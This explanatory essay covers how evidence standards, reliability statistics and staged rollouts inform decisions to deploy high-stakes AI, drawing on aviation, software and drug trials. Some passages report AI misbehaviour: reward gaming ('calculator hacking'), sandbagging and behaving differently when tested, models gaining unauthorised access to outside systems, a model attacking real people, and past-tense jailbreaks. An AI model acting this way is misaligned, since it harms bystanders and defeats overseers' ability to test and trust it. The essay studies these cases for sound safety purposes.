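# How staged rollout and evidence standards shape decisions to deploy high-stakes AI systems

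## What a deployment decision is and why testing alone cannot settle it

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), it was the company's first model to reach "Critical", the top level of its scale for cybersecurity risk. With the right tools, a model at this level can find unknown flaws in well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released it with stronger safeguards and tighter limits on advanced cybersecurity work, after judging the remaining risk low enough.

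A deployment decision is a choice about whether to put a system to real use, for whom, and on what conditions. Companies and regulators face comparable choices about driverless cars, airliners and nuclear reactors. In each case, the people deciding must act before they know everything they would like to, and they can learn some of it only from use.

### The parts of the decision

A deployment decision is about whether to release a system, meaning a model together with the tools and filters around it, for a proposed use and group of users. The same model might be acceptable for a few hundred monitored users but unacceptable as a free download, so asking only whether it "is safe" leaves out most of the decision. With Astra, OpenAI separated general use from advanced cybersecurity work, which would go first to a small group of testers (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*, 2026).

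Safeguards are measures that reduce the risk, such as training the model to refuse harmful requests, using software to screen for misuse, monitoring, and limiting access. Evidence is any information about how dangerous the system is and how well the safeguards work. Much of it comes from tests, but OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) also lists expert consultation, experience with other deployed models, monitoring after release, and investigations of incidents. Developers usually report the evidence in a system card, a document they publish with the model. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers OpenAI's own tests along with evaluations by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and Apollo Research, a safety lab.

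Somebody also has to make the decision, and at AI companies this is normally the company's own leadership. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out that in aviation, the US Federal Aviation Administration, rather than any manufacturer, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. Finally, a decision needs a plan for reversing it, covering what happens, and how quickly, if the evidence turns out to have been wrong.

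Internal deployment is use by a company's own staff, and external deployment is use by customers or the public. The difference matters because companies often deploy their newest systems internally first, and Ziosi and colleagues find that outsiders know far less about how companies decide on internal deployment than about how they release products. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) sets out separate protections for research, internal deployment and external deployment.

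Staged rollout means widening use in steps, with a decision at each step to continue, hold or withdraw. A gate is a point that a system may not pass until it meets stated conditions and a named person or body agrees. Without gates, the number of users rises on schedule whatever happens.

The evidence standard specifies what kind and strength of evidence is enough to proceed, and who must supply it. It applies to the residual risk, which is the risk that remains with the safeguards in place. This risk is almost never zero, so whoever approves a deployment accepts some of it, whether or not they record how much.

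### How models reach users, and what a developer can undo

People mostly use frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, through hosted access. The model stays on computers the developer controls, and users send it requests through an app or a programming interface. The developer can watch for misuse, tighten a filter, suspend an account or restore an older model.

Trusted access is a narrower form of staged rollout, in which the developer gives vetted users abilities that it withholds from the public. One example is OpenAI's Daybreak Blue, a programme for defensive cybersecurity work. OpenAI and Anthropic release some models to selected partners first, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The developer can withdraw trusted access too, but the approach depends on the developer having vetted the right people.

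Once a developer releases a model's weights (the numbers the model learned in training) for download, no one can recall the copies. Anyone who has a copy can run the model on their own machines, where the developer can't monitor its use. The safeguards are also weaker because users can retrain the model. Ziosi and colleagues report that attackers can often restore harmful abilities that developers had tried to remove. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy for severe risks, releasing the weights of an existing model can therefore call for a new assessment, even if the model has not changed.

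Even hosted access is only partly reversible. Switching a model off prevents further use, but it doesn't stop an attack program the model has already written, and it disrupts customers who rely on the model. Withdrawing a model helps least with the dangers that developers worry about most. One of OpenAI's criteria for tracking a capability is that its harms would be immediate or impossible to remedy.

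### Two ways to be wrong

A decision-maker can release a system that turns out to be harmful, or withhold one that would have been safe and useful. The first error is easier to see, because a harmful release hurts people and makes the news, while the people who would have benefited from a withheld system usually never find out.

Both errors are avoidable when the evidence is clear. Otherwise, the outcome depends on which side has the burden of proof, meaning it must make its case before the default changes.

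| Rule when the evidence is unclear | If the system is in fact harmful | If the system is in fact safe and useful |
|---|---|---|
| Release unless someone shows that it is harmful | Error: harmful release | Right result |
| Withhold unless the developer shows that it is safe | Right result | Error: lost benefit |

In a hypothetical set of 100 candidate systems, 10 are harmful. Testing correctly classifies 60 of the 100, leaving 4 harmful systems and 36 safe ones in doubt. Releasing all the doubtful systems would let out the 4 harmful ones, while withholding them all would hold back the 36 safe ones. Withholding is still better if releasing one harmful system does more than nine times as much damage as withholding one safe system. That is plausible for a model that could help with a biological weapon, but unlikely for one that sometimes gives bad cooking advice. Changing the burden of proof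 only exchanges one error for the other, while better evidence reduces both by leaving fewer systems in doubt.

A single company may use both rules. Under OpenAI's framework, if a model's automated test scores stay below preset levels, the company's safety advisers may conclude that it is not dangerously capable and recommend no further action. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which the policy calls for stronger safeguards. Once a model crosses one, the burden moves to the people who want to release it, who must show that those safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. How the company treats a borderline result therefore matters a good deal. With Astra, OpenAI leaned towards caution. It announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) that it could not rule out critical capability, and over the following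 weeks it delayed parts of the model's development and release.

Caution can still cause the second error after release, on a smaller scale, when checks wrongly block individual tasks. OpenAI warned that Astra's extra checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including work by people defending computer systems against attack.

### Why tests leave a gap

More testing reduces the doubt up to a point, but some remains however long the test suite gets.

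One reason testing alone cannot settle a deployment decision is that the worst failures are rare. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), a team at OpenAI measured how often the company's models misbehaved in real ChatGPT traffic. A way of gaming the training process that the team calls "calculator hacking" appeared in about 35 of every 100,000 conversations with GPT-5.4. A test on 1,000 ordinary conversations would probably contain no instance of it. The team also predicted that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would appear in 0.003% or more of conversations, roughly the lowest rate it expected to detect. In a service handling 100 million conversations a day, a fault just below that rate would still occur almost 3,000 times daily. That is tolerable for most faults, but even one case is too many for what OpenAI classes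 as severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Because some failures are rare, testers choose prompts that are likely to provoke them, but this makes the test less like real use. Williams and colleagues compared two ways of forecasting how a new model would behave after release. The standard method used difficult prompts that had caused trouble before. The other took real conversations with the previous model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. For types of forbidden content whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, forecasts from the difficult prompts got the direction of change right 54% of the time, barely better than chance, while forecasts from the replayed conversations were right 92% of the time.

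That is good evidence that tests improve as they come closer to real use, though the replay method also had failures. For GPT-5.4 it predicted 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 conversations, about a twentieth of the true rate. On average it also did no better than assuming the new model would misbehave as often as the old one, partly because many rates had barely changed. The team attributes most of the method's large errors to differences between the replay and the live product, especially in how tools behaved, and thinks better engineering could fix many of them. The study left out business customers, programming tools and conversations with attached files, so it provides little evidence about those uses.

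Models can also notice that they are being tested and behave differently. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the research, describes experiments in which models scored below their real ability, and concludes that benchmark scores do not reliably predict real-world behaviour. Some harms also build up too slowly for a short test to catch. Ziosi and colleagues cite the case of a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, after ChatGPT had given harmful advice over months and across many chats. Even brief use by a company's own staff can expose problems that tests missed. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures*, reports that this happened with a long-running OpenAI model, and that the company paused internal use of the model.

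The remaining problem is that people and other systems adapt after a model is released. Some users study a model's safeguards in order to defeat them, which can take little skill. Researchers cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* got past safety training by putting harmful requests in the past tense. Ziosi and colleagues note that one public competition collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on models from seven companies. Well-meaning users also find new methods, so OpenAI treats any single measurement of a model's abilities as a lower bound on what people will eventually get out of it. The product may change too. On 29 September 2026, less than four weeks after Astra's release, OpenAI added an appendix to the system card about always-on agents built on the model.

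A decision-maker can allow for some of this by leaving a safety margin, which means stopping well short of unacceptable risk. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers should leave a margin that covers later gains in ability, abilities that tests failed to bring out, and safeguards that users may get around. Ziosi and colleagues find that companies' own thresholds often include no such margin.

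### From a test result to a decision

OpenAI's April 2025 framework is one detailed example of the steps between a test and a release, although Axios reported that the company was rewriting it by August 2026. Staff run automated tests on the model and put the results in a capabilities report. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, reads the report and decides whether the model has crossed a capability threshold, has not crossed one, or needs deeper study, for instance by outside experts. If it has crossed one, staff write a safeguards report, which lists how severe harm could occur, the safeguards against each possibility, how well those safeguards work, and the residual risk. The group can then recommend deployment, ask for more evidence about the safeguards, or find them inadequate and propose stronger ones or a narrower release. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision,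 with oversight from a committee of the board. After release, the company continues to monitor the model and has to review whether the safeguards are still sufficient if it finds reasonable evidence that they are not working as expected. Some developers also set out their reasoning as a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. OpenAI is still working towards this, according to its September 2026 *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*.

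## How much confidence failure-free testing gives

When a system passes every test, its developer learns that failures are not very common. How rare they must be depends on the number of tests and how closely the tests resembled real use. The number is easier to account for, because a short calculation turns it into an upper limit on the failure rate.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system has the same probability, p, of failing on every trial, and the trials are independent, meaning the result of one doesn't affect the others. A trial could be one request to a chatbot or one hour of flight. The probability of no failure in one trial is 1 − p, so the probability of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n.

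A high failure rate would make a long clean run very unlikely. By convention, statisticians rule out any value of p that would produce such a run less than 5% of the time. The highest value they can't rule out is the one for which (1 − p)^n equals 0.05. Solving for p gives:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

After n trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is close to 3/n if n is more than a few dozen, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. This approximation is known as the rule of three. After 100 clean trials, for example, it gives 3%, and the exact bound is 2.95%. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but the test cannot show whether it is.

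| Upper bound on failure rate | Clean trials needed | Failures a day at that rate, with a billion uses | Time on one machine, if a trial lasts an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 1,000,000 | 125 days |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 1,000 | about 340 years |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 1 | about 340,000 years |

A developer would need 3 million clean trials to support an upper limit of one in a million on the failure rate. At that rate, a service that people use a billion times a day could still fail 1,000 times daily. Language models in public use process billions of queries a day, according to *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025). To lower the limit to one failure a day, the developer would need 3 billion clean trials, equal to three days of the service's traffic.

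Testing is harder to complete when each trial is an hour of operation that can't be sped up. Aviation's target is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours, and supporting it would take 3 billion hours without such a failure. Even 10,000 machines running day and night would need 34 years. For driverless cars, each trial is a mile, and the same rule gives the distance a fleet must drive without a fatal crash.

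All of this assumes that no trial fails. A single failure raises the upper bound on the failure rate from about 3/n to 4.7/n, so the tester needs almost 60% more trials to support the same claim.

### Why testing cannot show ultra-high reliability

Two papers from 1993 set out what this means for software that controls aircraft and other dangerous machinery. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour flight. Such a system would run for an average of 10 billion hours, or 1.1 million years, before it failed. The shortest useful test, which stops at the first failure, would be expected to take that long with one copy of the system and 114 years with 10,000 copies. Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, thought testers could rarely afford more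 than 10 copies because such systems were expensive.

Even when software gets more reliable as developers fix the faults they find, testing it to the target can take far too long. Reliability growth models try to account for this improvement by fitting a curve to past results and extending it. Butler and Finelli applied this method to data from an earlier experiment on six programs. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to less than 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend continued, developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years. Across the six programs, the estimates for this last step ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

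Progress slows because the faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first, leaving the ones that rarely appear. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in every 5,000 years of running. It also points out that a fix can introduce a new fault. The earlier record therefore no longer counts in full, and testers need another long run without failures to be confident that the fix was safe. An AI developer who retrains a model to remove one bad behaviour has the same problem.

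Butler and Finelli found that the required test may still be feasible if a system rarely receives inputs in real use and testers can run through them quickly. If the system receives one input a month in service and each input takes a tenth of a second to test, the whole test would take 16 days. Language models share part of this advantage, since a developer can run thousands of copies at once and get through millions of prompts. Marking the answers is harder, because, as Butler and Finelli warned, checking an output often takes longer than producing it. An expert may need hours to decide whether a long technical answer would help someone build a weapon.

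Littlewood and Strigini approached the problem from the other end, by asking how long a clean record can be expected to continue. They used Bayesian statistics, in which an observer starts with beliefs about the failure rate and revises them as results come in. To represent an observer who knows almost nothing, they treated every failure rate as equally plausible at the start. After t₀ hours without a failure, the chance of another t clean hours is then:

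t₀ / (t₀ + t)

If t equals t₀, the probability of no failure is one half, so a system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has only even odds of running for another 1,000 without failing. The observer can be 90% confident that it will not fail in the next 111 hours, but only 10% confident that it will not fail in the next 9,000. Establishing even odds of a billion failure-free hours would require a billion failure-free hours of testing.

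This result is consistent with the rule of three, though it seems much more pessimistic. After 1,000 hours without a failure, the rule's upper limit on the failure rate is 3 per 1,000 hours. The chance of another 1,000 failure-free hours would be about 5% at that rate and close to 100% at a very low rate. The observer doesn't know the true rate, so the 50% figure is an average over all possible rates, with more weight on those that fit the record better.

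Littlewood and Strigini admit that this starting point is unrealistic, because engineers usually know something about what they have built. But they argue that representing ignorance differently cannot close a gap of several orders of magnitude.

### What prior evidence can add

Good prior evidence makes a failure-free test more convincing, but for very reliable systems, nearly all the confidence has to come from the prior evidence. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, a system is required to have even odds of running for a million hours without failure, and it has just completed 1,000 hours without one. An observer can conclude that it meets the requirement only if they were already 46% sure before the test that it would last a million hours, because the test adds only four percentage points.

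Prior confidence in a system can come from the track record of the people and methods behind it. If a method has succeeded all n times it was used, and the observer had no opinion about it beforehand, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes in a row, that chance is 11/12, so the next product has about an 8% chance of falling short, which is far too high if its failure could kill thousands of people. The formula also assumes that the new product is like the old ones. This assumption is weak for frontier models, since developers release them largely because they can do things their predecessors couldn't.

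Engineers can also build structures stronger than they need to be. A bridge that holds 100 tonnes will hold 50, so engineers can learn a lot about how it will handle ordinary traffic by testing it under an extreme load. Software has no comparable measure of stress, and a program may handle a huge input correctly and then fail on a small, odd one. Language models have the same problem, since requests phrased in the past tense have gotten around safety training.

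Developers can combine several safeguards, but the miss rates can be multiplied only if the safeguards fail independently. If two independent safeguards each miss one attack in 1,000, both will miss only one in a million. Testers could then support that claim with a few thousand trials of each safeguard instead of 3 million trials of the pair. Both 1993 papers reject this argument for software. Littlewood and Strigini report that when separate teams wrote different versions of the same program in experiments, combining the versions helped much less than independence would imply. Some inputs are hard, so a second version is more likely to fail where the first one has. The same may well be true of a model trained to refuse and a filter that screens its answers, since an unusual phrasing could get past both, so the tester has to measure them together.

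Littlewood and Strigini conclude that combining evidence from different sources helps, but not enough to establish ultra-high reliability. They suggest designing the surrounding system so that the software doesn't need to be that reliable. Guidelines for the British nuclear industry, for example, did not let designers assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, however good it looked.

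### Forecasting rare failures from near misses

To learn more from each trial, Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, measured each prompt's probability of producing a harmful answer, which they call its elicitation probability. An ordinary test records only whether the model gave a harmful answer. But a language model's output is partly random, so a prompt that gets a refusal once may get a harmful answer on another attempt.

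If every prompt in a set has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, a tester who tries 1,000 prompts once each has about a 90% chance of seeing no failure. With 100,000 prompts, at least one failure is almost certain. Measuring each prompt's probability of a harmful answer would reveal the danger in the small test, before any failure had occurred.

Real prompts differ greatly, and much of the risk comes from the few worst ones. The method therefore uses the ten test prompts with the highest elicitation probabilities to estimate how quickly the probability rises as prompts become rarer. The team expected −log(−log p) to rise linearly with log n, where p is the elicitation probability of the worst prompt in a set of n. This expectation comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records.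 Extending the line from a set of 1,000 prompts gives a forecast of the elicitation probability of the worst prompt in 100,000.

The team had a model write large numbers of prompts asking how to make each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Using 2024 versions of Anthropic's Claude models, they then made forecasts from small samples of the prompts and compared them with results from the full sets. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 86% of the time. Across all the sample sizes and models in the main experiment, forecasts were that close 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some of the misses were very large. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, while a simpler statistical model did so 72% of the time. Underestimates are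 the more dangerous error because they might persuade a developer to release a model that is not ready.

Most of these forecasts concerned the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute to calculate. In a smaller experiment, the team had a model write full answers and checked them for key information. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst prompt would work more than half the time.

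This is useful evidence, and much better than counting failures in a small test. However, the largest forecasts covered a thousandfold increase in volume, while going from 1,000 test prompts to a billion uses is a millionfold increase. The team expects the trend to continue, but checking this would require generating millions or billions of prompts. The test and "deployment" prompts also came from the same source, so the experiments show how risk grows with volume when nothing else changes.

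### Where the assumptions fail for AI models

After release, the most serious problem for the rule of three is that attackers choose their inputs. A model might pass 3 million random prompts and still have one phrasing that defeats its safeguards every time. Once someone posts that phrasing online, the failure rate among people who copy it is close to 100%. The important measure is then how much effort it takes to find such a phrasing. According to a UK government announcement from December 2025, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, testers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) could still get around the safeguards of every system they tried, but the time they needed to find a general method rose from minutes to several hours between model generations.

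Ordinary users change their habits too. Littlewood and Strigini stressed in 1993 that a program's reliability always depends on the setting in which it is used, and that nobody then knew how to convert a result from one setting to another. A developer can therefore learn little from a clean record in short chats about how the model will behave when it spends a day working on a company's files.

Trials may also be less independent than they look, and testers can miss failures. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests. The company found three of them in a search of about 141,000 transcripts, but that search overlooked a batch of relevant transcripts that contained the fourth. A later search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious. All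 four cases came from one partner's tests, in which a configuration error had connected the models to the open internet, so the overall rate of four in 481 million is very little evidence of how the models behave in that situation. If a search catches only half of all failures, finding none supports an upper bound of 6/n rather than 3/n.

A few failures can also weaken the prior confidence a developer was relying on. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour as "low" rather than "very low" because incidents had made the company less certain.

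Tests of dangerous abilities are reassuring when a model fails the tasks, but once it can do nearly all of them, the benchmark is saturated and can no longer show how far the model's abilities extend. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it gave only to selected partners, states that the company's assessments of capability "increasingly rely on subjective judgments rather than easy-to-interpret empirical results". Because the model had saturated many of Anthropic's most objective tests, the company relied on trends in performance, which it calls "highly noisy", and the impressions of staff who had used the model. Anthropic still concluded that the model could not compress two years of AI progress into one, but with less confidence than for any earlier model.

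Trials with people avoid some of these problems, but they are small. In one of Anthropic's trials, biology PhD graduates used the model to plan a catastrophic biological attack, and none produced a plan without critical flaws. If such a trial had 20 participants and all failed, the upper bound on the success rate would still be 14%.

The last assumption is that a system behaves the same way whether or not someone is testing it. This assumption is safe for a bridge and usually for ordinary software, but it is doubtful for recent AI models. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes a test in which a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered, in 96% of cases, the possibility that it was in an evaluation.

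A model can consider that it may be in a test without acting on that thought. Anthropic tried to measure how often the thought affected behaviour by examining the model's internal activity during the company's behavioural tests. It judged that awareness of testing had shaped a real choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the company says almost nothing about how the behaviour changed, or by how much. The objection is fair, because readers need this information to decide how far to discount the results.

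Suppose, pessimistically, that a model recognises 96% of tests and behaves well in those whatever it would do in real use. Only 120,000 of 3 million clean trials would then be informative, and the upper bound on the failure rate would rise from one in a million to one in 40,000. The true effect is probably smaller, but nobody has measured it well enough to say. According to a system card passage quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, Apollo Research found no egregious misalignment in an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. But the model mentioned being tested so often that Apollo did not expect to learn much about its alignment without substantial further experiments. In AISI's tests, neither Mythos Preview nor Claude Opus 4.7 spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research, but AISI could not rule out that the models behaved well because they recognised the evaluation.

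Bad behaviour in a test is informative even when the model believes the situation is artificial. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied an incident in which Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with its task. When the team recreated the situation, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of a simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers advise evaluators to count such behaviour as important evidence of a failure, regardless of whether the model reasons that it is in a simulation.

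## How a staged rollout limits harm and gathers evidence

Real use reveals failures that tests miss. A staged rollout gathers evidence of these failures from a small group first, which limits the damage they do.

### One stage from start to finish

Suppose a company has built an AI assistant that can write emails and edit files. The company might first release it to 500 volunteers and let it draft emails but not send them. Having fewer users limits how often something can go wrong, and restricting the uses limits how bad each failure can be.

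Before anyone gets access, the company writes down what it will measure and which results would stop the rollout. For example, the rollout might stop if the assistant deletes a file without permission even once, or if complaints reach twice the rate for the current version. People with a launch date to meet can usually find a reason to discount a bad result, so they should agree on the rule before they see the results. The plan also needs to state how long the stage will last and who has the authority to stop it, and to include a withdrawal procedure that staff have already tested.

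The volunteers then start using the assistant, while staff read complaints and check samples of its work. At the end of the stage, the person in charge widens access, keeps it the same, or withdraws the assistant. Widening access can mean adding users or permissions, but a company that adds both at once will struggle to tell which caused a new problem. If staff fix a fault, they should repeat at least part of the stage, since the fix may have introduced another fault.

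### Canary releases in software

The simplest staged rollout is a canary release, in which engineers send a small share of a service's traffic to the new version and compare it with the old one. In an example from Google's *Canarying Releases*, the new version fails on 20% of requests but receives only 5% of the traffic, so the failure rate for the whole service is 1%. Engineers who looked only at the total might mistake that for ordinary noise, so they need to track the two versions separately. Google also warns against replacing the old version completely and comparing results before and after, because with a Monday release that could mean comparing a working day with a weekend.

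Engineers want to keep checking the results so they can stop a bad release early. But a standard statistical test with a 5% chance of a false alarm keeps that rate only if they use it once. If they apply it at five evenly spaced points as data comes in, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 14%. Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian (2022), in *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing*, report that developers at Netflix were repeating standard tests in this way. They propose a sequential test, which sets a stricter standard at each check so that the total false alarm rate stays below a chosen limit, however often engineers check. The test also compares the full range of results instead of only the averages, because a new version could leave the average delay unchanged while making a few viewers wait much longer for a video to start.

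Waze, a navigation company, estimates that canary releases can prevent a quarter of all incidents on its services, according to Davidovich and Chamley's *Canary analysis*. This is Waze's own estimate, but there is also evidence from a company that skipped this step. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed Windows computers. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains that the company released its main software in stages, starting with its own staff and then early adopters, but did not do this for the small, frequent updates used to detect new threats. CrowdStrike withdrew the faulty update after 78 minutes. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that it had affected 8.5 million devices by then. CrowdStrike then promised to use canary releases for the small, frequent updates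 too.

Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, had two outages in late 2025. InfoQ's *Cloudflare Launches "Code Orange"* (2026) reports that both followed configuration changes that reached the whole network almost instantly. The first disrupted traffic for over two hours, and the second affected about 28% of the applications behind the network for 25 minutes. Cloudflare now rolls out most such changes gradually and reverses them automatically if its monitoring detects problems.

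A developer can run a careful canary release of an AI model and still miss a failure. A crashed computer or a failed web request is easy to detect, but a model that gives someone dangerous medical advice may produce no error.

### The arithmetic of a rare failure

Suppose a model fails seriously once in every 50,000 sessions, and the developer recognises each failure on the day it happens. The chance of at least one failure in n sessions is 1 − (1 − 1/50,000)^n, so a stage of 10,000 sessions has an 18% chance of revealing the problem, and a stage of 200,000 has a 98% chance. The two stages together would cause about four failures, while a full release with 20 million sessions on the first day would cause about 400 that day. There is still a 1.5% chance that neither stage produces a failure, in which case the full release would go ahead and cause those 400 failures.

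This saving depends heavily on how quickly the developer recognises a failure. In the table below, each stage lasts one day, full release begins on the third day, and the developer withdraws the model once it recognises a failure from the second stage.

| Time to recognise a failure | Failures with immediate full release | Failures with two one-day stages | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 400 | about 4 | 99% |
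| 7 days | 2,800 | about 2,400 | 14% |
| 30 days | 12,000 | about 11,600 | 3% |

If a failure takes a week to come to light, the model has been in full release for six days before the developer recognises the first one, so the stages have only postponed most of the harm. Holding each stage for a week, at 10,000 and then 200,000 sessions a day, reduces the total to about 30 failures but delays full release by 12 days. A stage therefore has to last at least as long as a failure takes to come to light.

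The developer may also overlook some failures. If it notices only half of the failures, its chance of detecting the problem in the 200,000-session stage falls from 98% to 86%.

Four failures may be acceptable if each one means a lost file. If a single failure could kill thousands of people, the developer can't wait for one to happen. It has to look for warning signs, such as attempts that its safeguards barely stopped, and halt the rollout when it finds them.

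### How clean operation supports the next stage

If a stage ends without a failure, the developer must decide how much larger the next one can be. A calculation by Strigini (2025) helps explain why even a short record without accidents can be valuable. Suppose the chance of an accident is one in 10 million per mission if a safety argument is correct, but there is a 10% chance that the argument is wrong and the true figure is one in 100. The overall risk is then about one in 1,000 per mission, almost all of it because the argument might be wrong. After 300 missions without an accident, the argument looks much less likely to be wrong, and the overall risk falls to about one in 18,000.

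Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, turned this idea into a method for deciding how quickly to expand a fleet of driverless vehicles. The assessor starts with a probability, P, that the system has no fault that could cause an accident. If it does have one, it causes an accident on each trip with some unknown probability, q. After a number of trips without an accident ("past"), the probability of completing a further number ("future") without one is:

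[P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^(past + future)] / [P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^past]

Since nobody knows q, the method uses the value that gives the most pessimistic answer. At that value, the fault is just rare enough to have gone unnoticed so far. If q were higher, the fault would probably have appeared already, and if it were much lower, the fault would be unlikely to matter in the next stage.

The method gives a "confidence horizon", which is how much more the system can operate before the risk of an accident exceeds a chosen limit. The table shows how confident the assessor must be at the start that the system is fault-free.

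| Size of next stage, compared with all clean operation so far | Initial confidence for a 90% chance of no accident | For a 95% chance | For a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times as large | 84% | 92% | 98% |
| The same size | 67% | 82% | 96% |
| One-fifth as large | 26% | 50% | 86% |

An assessor who starts out 92% confident and wants a 95% chance of no accident can make the next stage five times as large as all accident-free operation so far. Going from 10,000 accident-free trips to a total of 20 million would take five stages. An assessor who starts out only 50% confident could make each stage only a fifth as large as all accident-free operation before it, and would need 42 stages.

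A growing fleet also uses up its allowance faster. In one of the paper's examples, five vehicles run for two years without an accident. That record of 120 vehicle-months supports another 600 vehicle-months of operation, which would last ten years with the same five vehicles but only about ten months if ten more joined every month.

All of this assumes that the initial confidence is justified, the system stays the same, and future trips resemble past ones. CrowdStrike's faulty update shows how a clean record can mislead. The company considered the success of earlier updates of the same type before approving this one. But The Hacker News (2024) reports that part of the software could handle only 20 input fields and the July update was the first to use a 21st, so the earlier successes provided no evidence about that field.

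The method also stops working after a single accident, which proves that the system is not fault-free. Bishop and colleagues think this is reasonable early on, when an accident in a supposedly very safe vehicle would be alarming. They also say that estimating the probability that a system is completely fault-free makes sense only for simple systems. For complex ones, the assessor can estimate the probability that accidents are too rare to matter over a short period.

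A frontier model certainly has faults, so a developer could apply this reasoning only to specific severe events, such as the model helping someone carry out an attack. Each update would also weaken the evidence from the record unless the developer could show that the update had not made the model more dangerous.

### Drug trials as a developed model

Drug developers have tested new drugs in stages for decades, and regulators check their plans. According to *Step 3*, a guide from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), phase 1 gives a drug to 20 to 100 people for several months to find a tolerable dose and look for immediate side effects. Phase 2 involves up to several hundred patients and provides more safety data and early evidence of whether the drug works. Phase 3 tests the benefit in 300 to 3,000 people over one to four years, and is more likely to show side effects that are rare or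 slow to appear. About 70% of drugs that enter phase 1 get past it, as do 33% of those that enter phase 2 and 25–30% of those that enter phase 3, so only 6 or 7 in every 100 get through all three.

Even phase 3 trials can miss rare side effects. If a side effect harms one patient in 10,000, a trial that gives the drug to 3,000 people has only a 26% chance of turning up at least one case. Companies therefore continue to study drugs after approval, in phase 4.

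The FDA also helps decide whether the company can proceed. Before the first human trial, the company must send the agency its animal results and study plans, and the agency has 30 days to review them. It can block the trial if participants would face unreasonable risk.

During a trial, a data monitoring committee may review the results as they come in. According to the law firm Hall Render (2024), this group of experts recommends whether to continue, change or stop the trial. FDA Law Blog notes that these committees usually see unblinded data, meaning they know which patients received the drug, so they can notice a pattern of harm that doctors without this information would miss. However, the committee only makes recommendations, and US regulations require one only for a narrow class of studies.

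Because the committee looks at the data repeatedly, it risks false alarms, as the Netflix engineers did. Trial designers therefore set stopping boundaries in advance, which specify how strong the evidence must be at each look to stop the trial. Under one standard rule, the Pocock boundary, a trial with five evenly spaced looks stops if a result at least as extreme as the one observed would occur by chance less than about 1.6% of the time. This keeps the total chance of a false alarm at 5%. Designers often require less evidence to stop a trial for harm than to stop it early for success.

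A small first stage can still cause serious harm if everyone in it is exposed at once. On 13 March 2006, researchers at Northwick Park Hospital in London gave six healthy volunteers an experimental antibody called TGN1412. According to *TGN1412* (Attarwala, 2010), the dose was 500 times smaller than one that had appeared safe in monkeys. All six suffered multiple organ failure and went into intensive care. Staff had dosed them only minutes apart, and the first volunteer was already ill when the last received the drug, so waiting long enough to watch for side effects might have limited the harm to one person.

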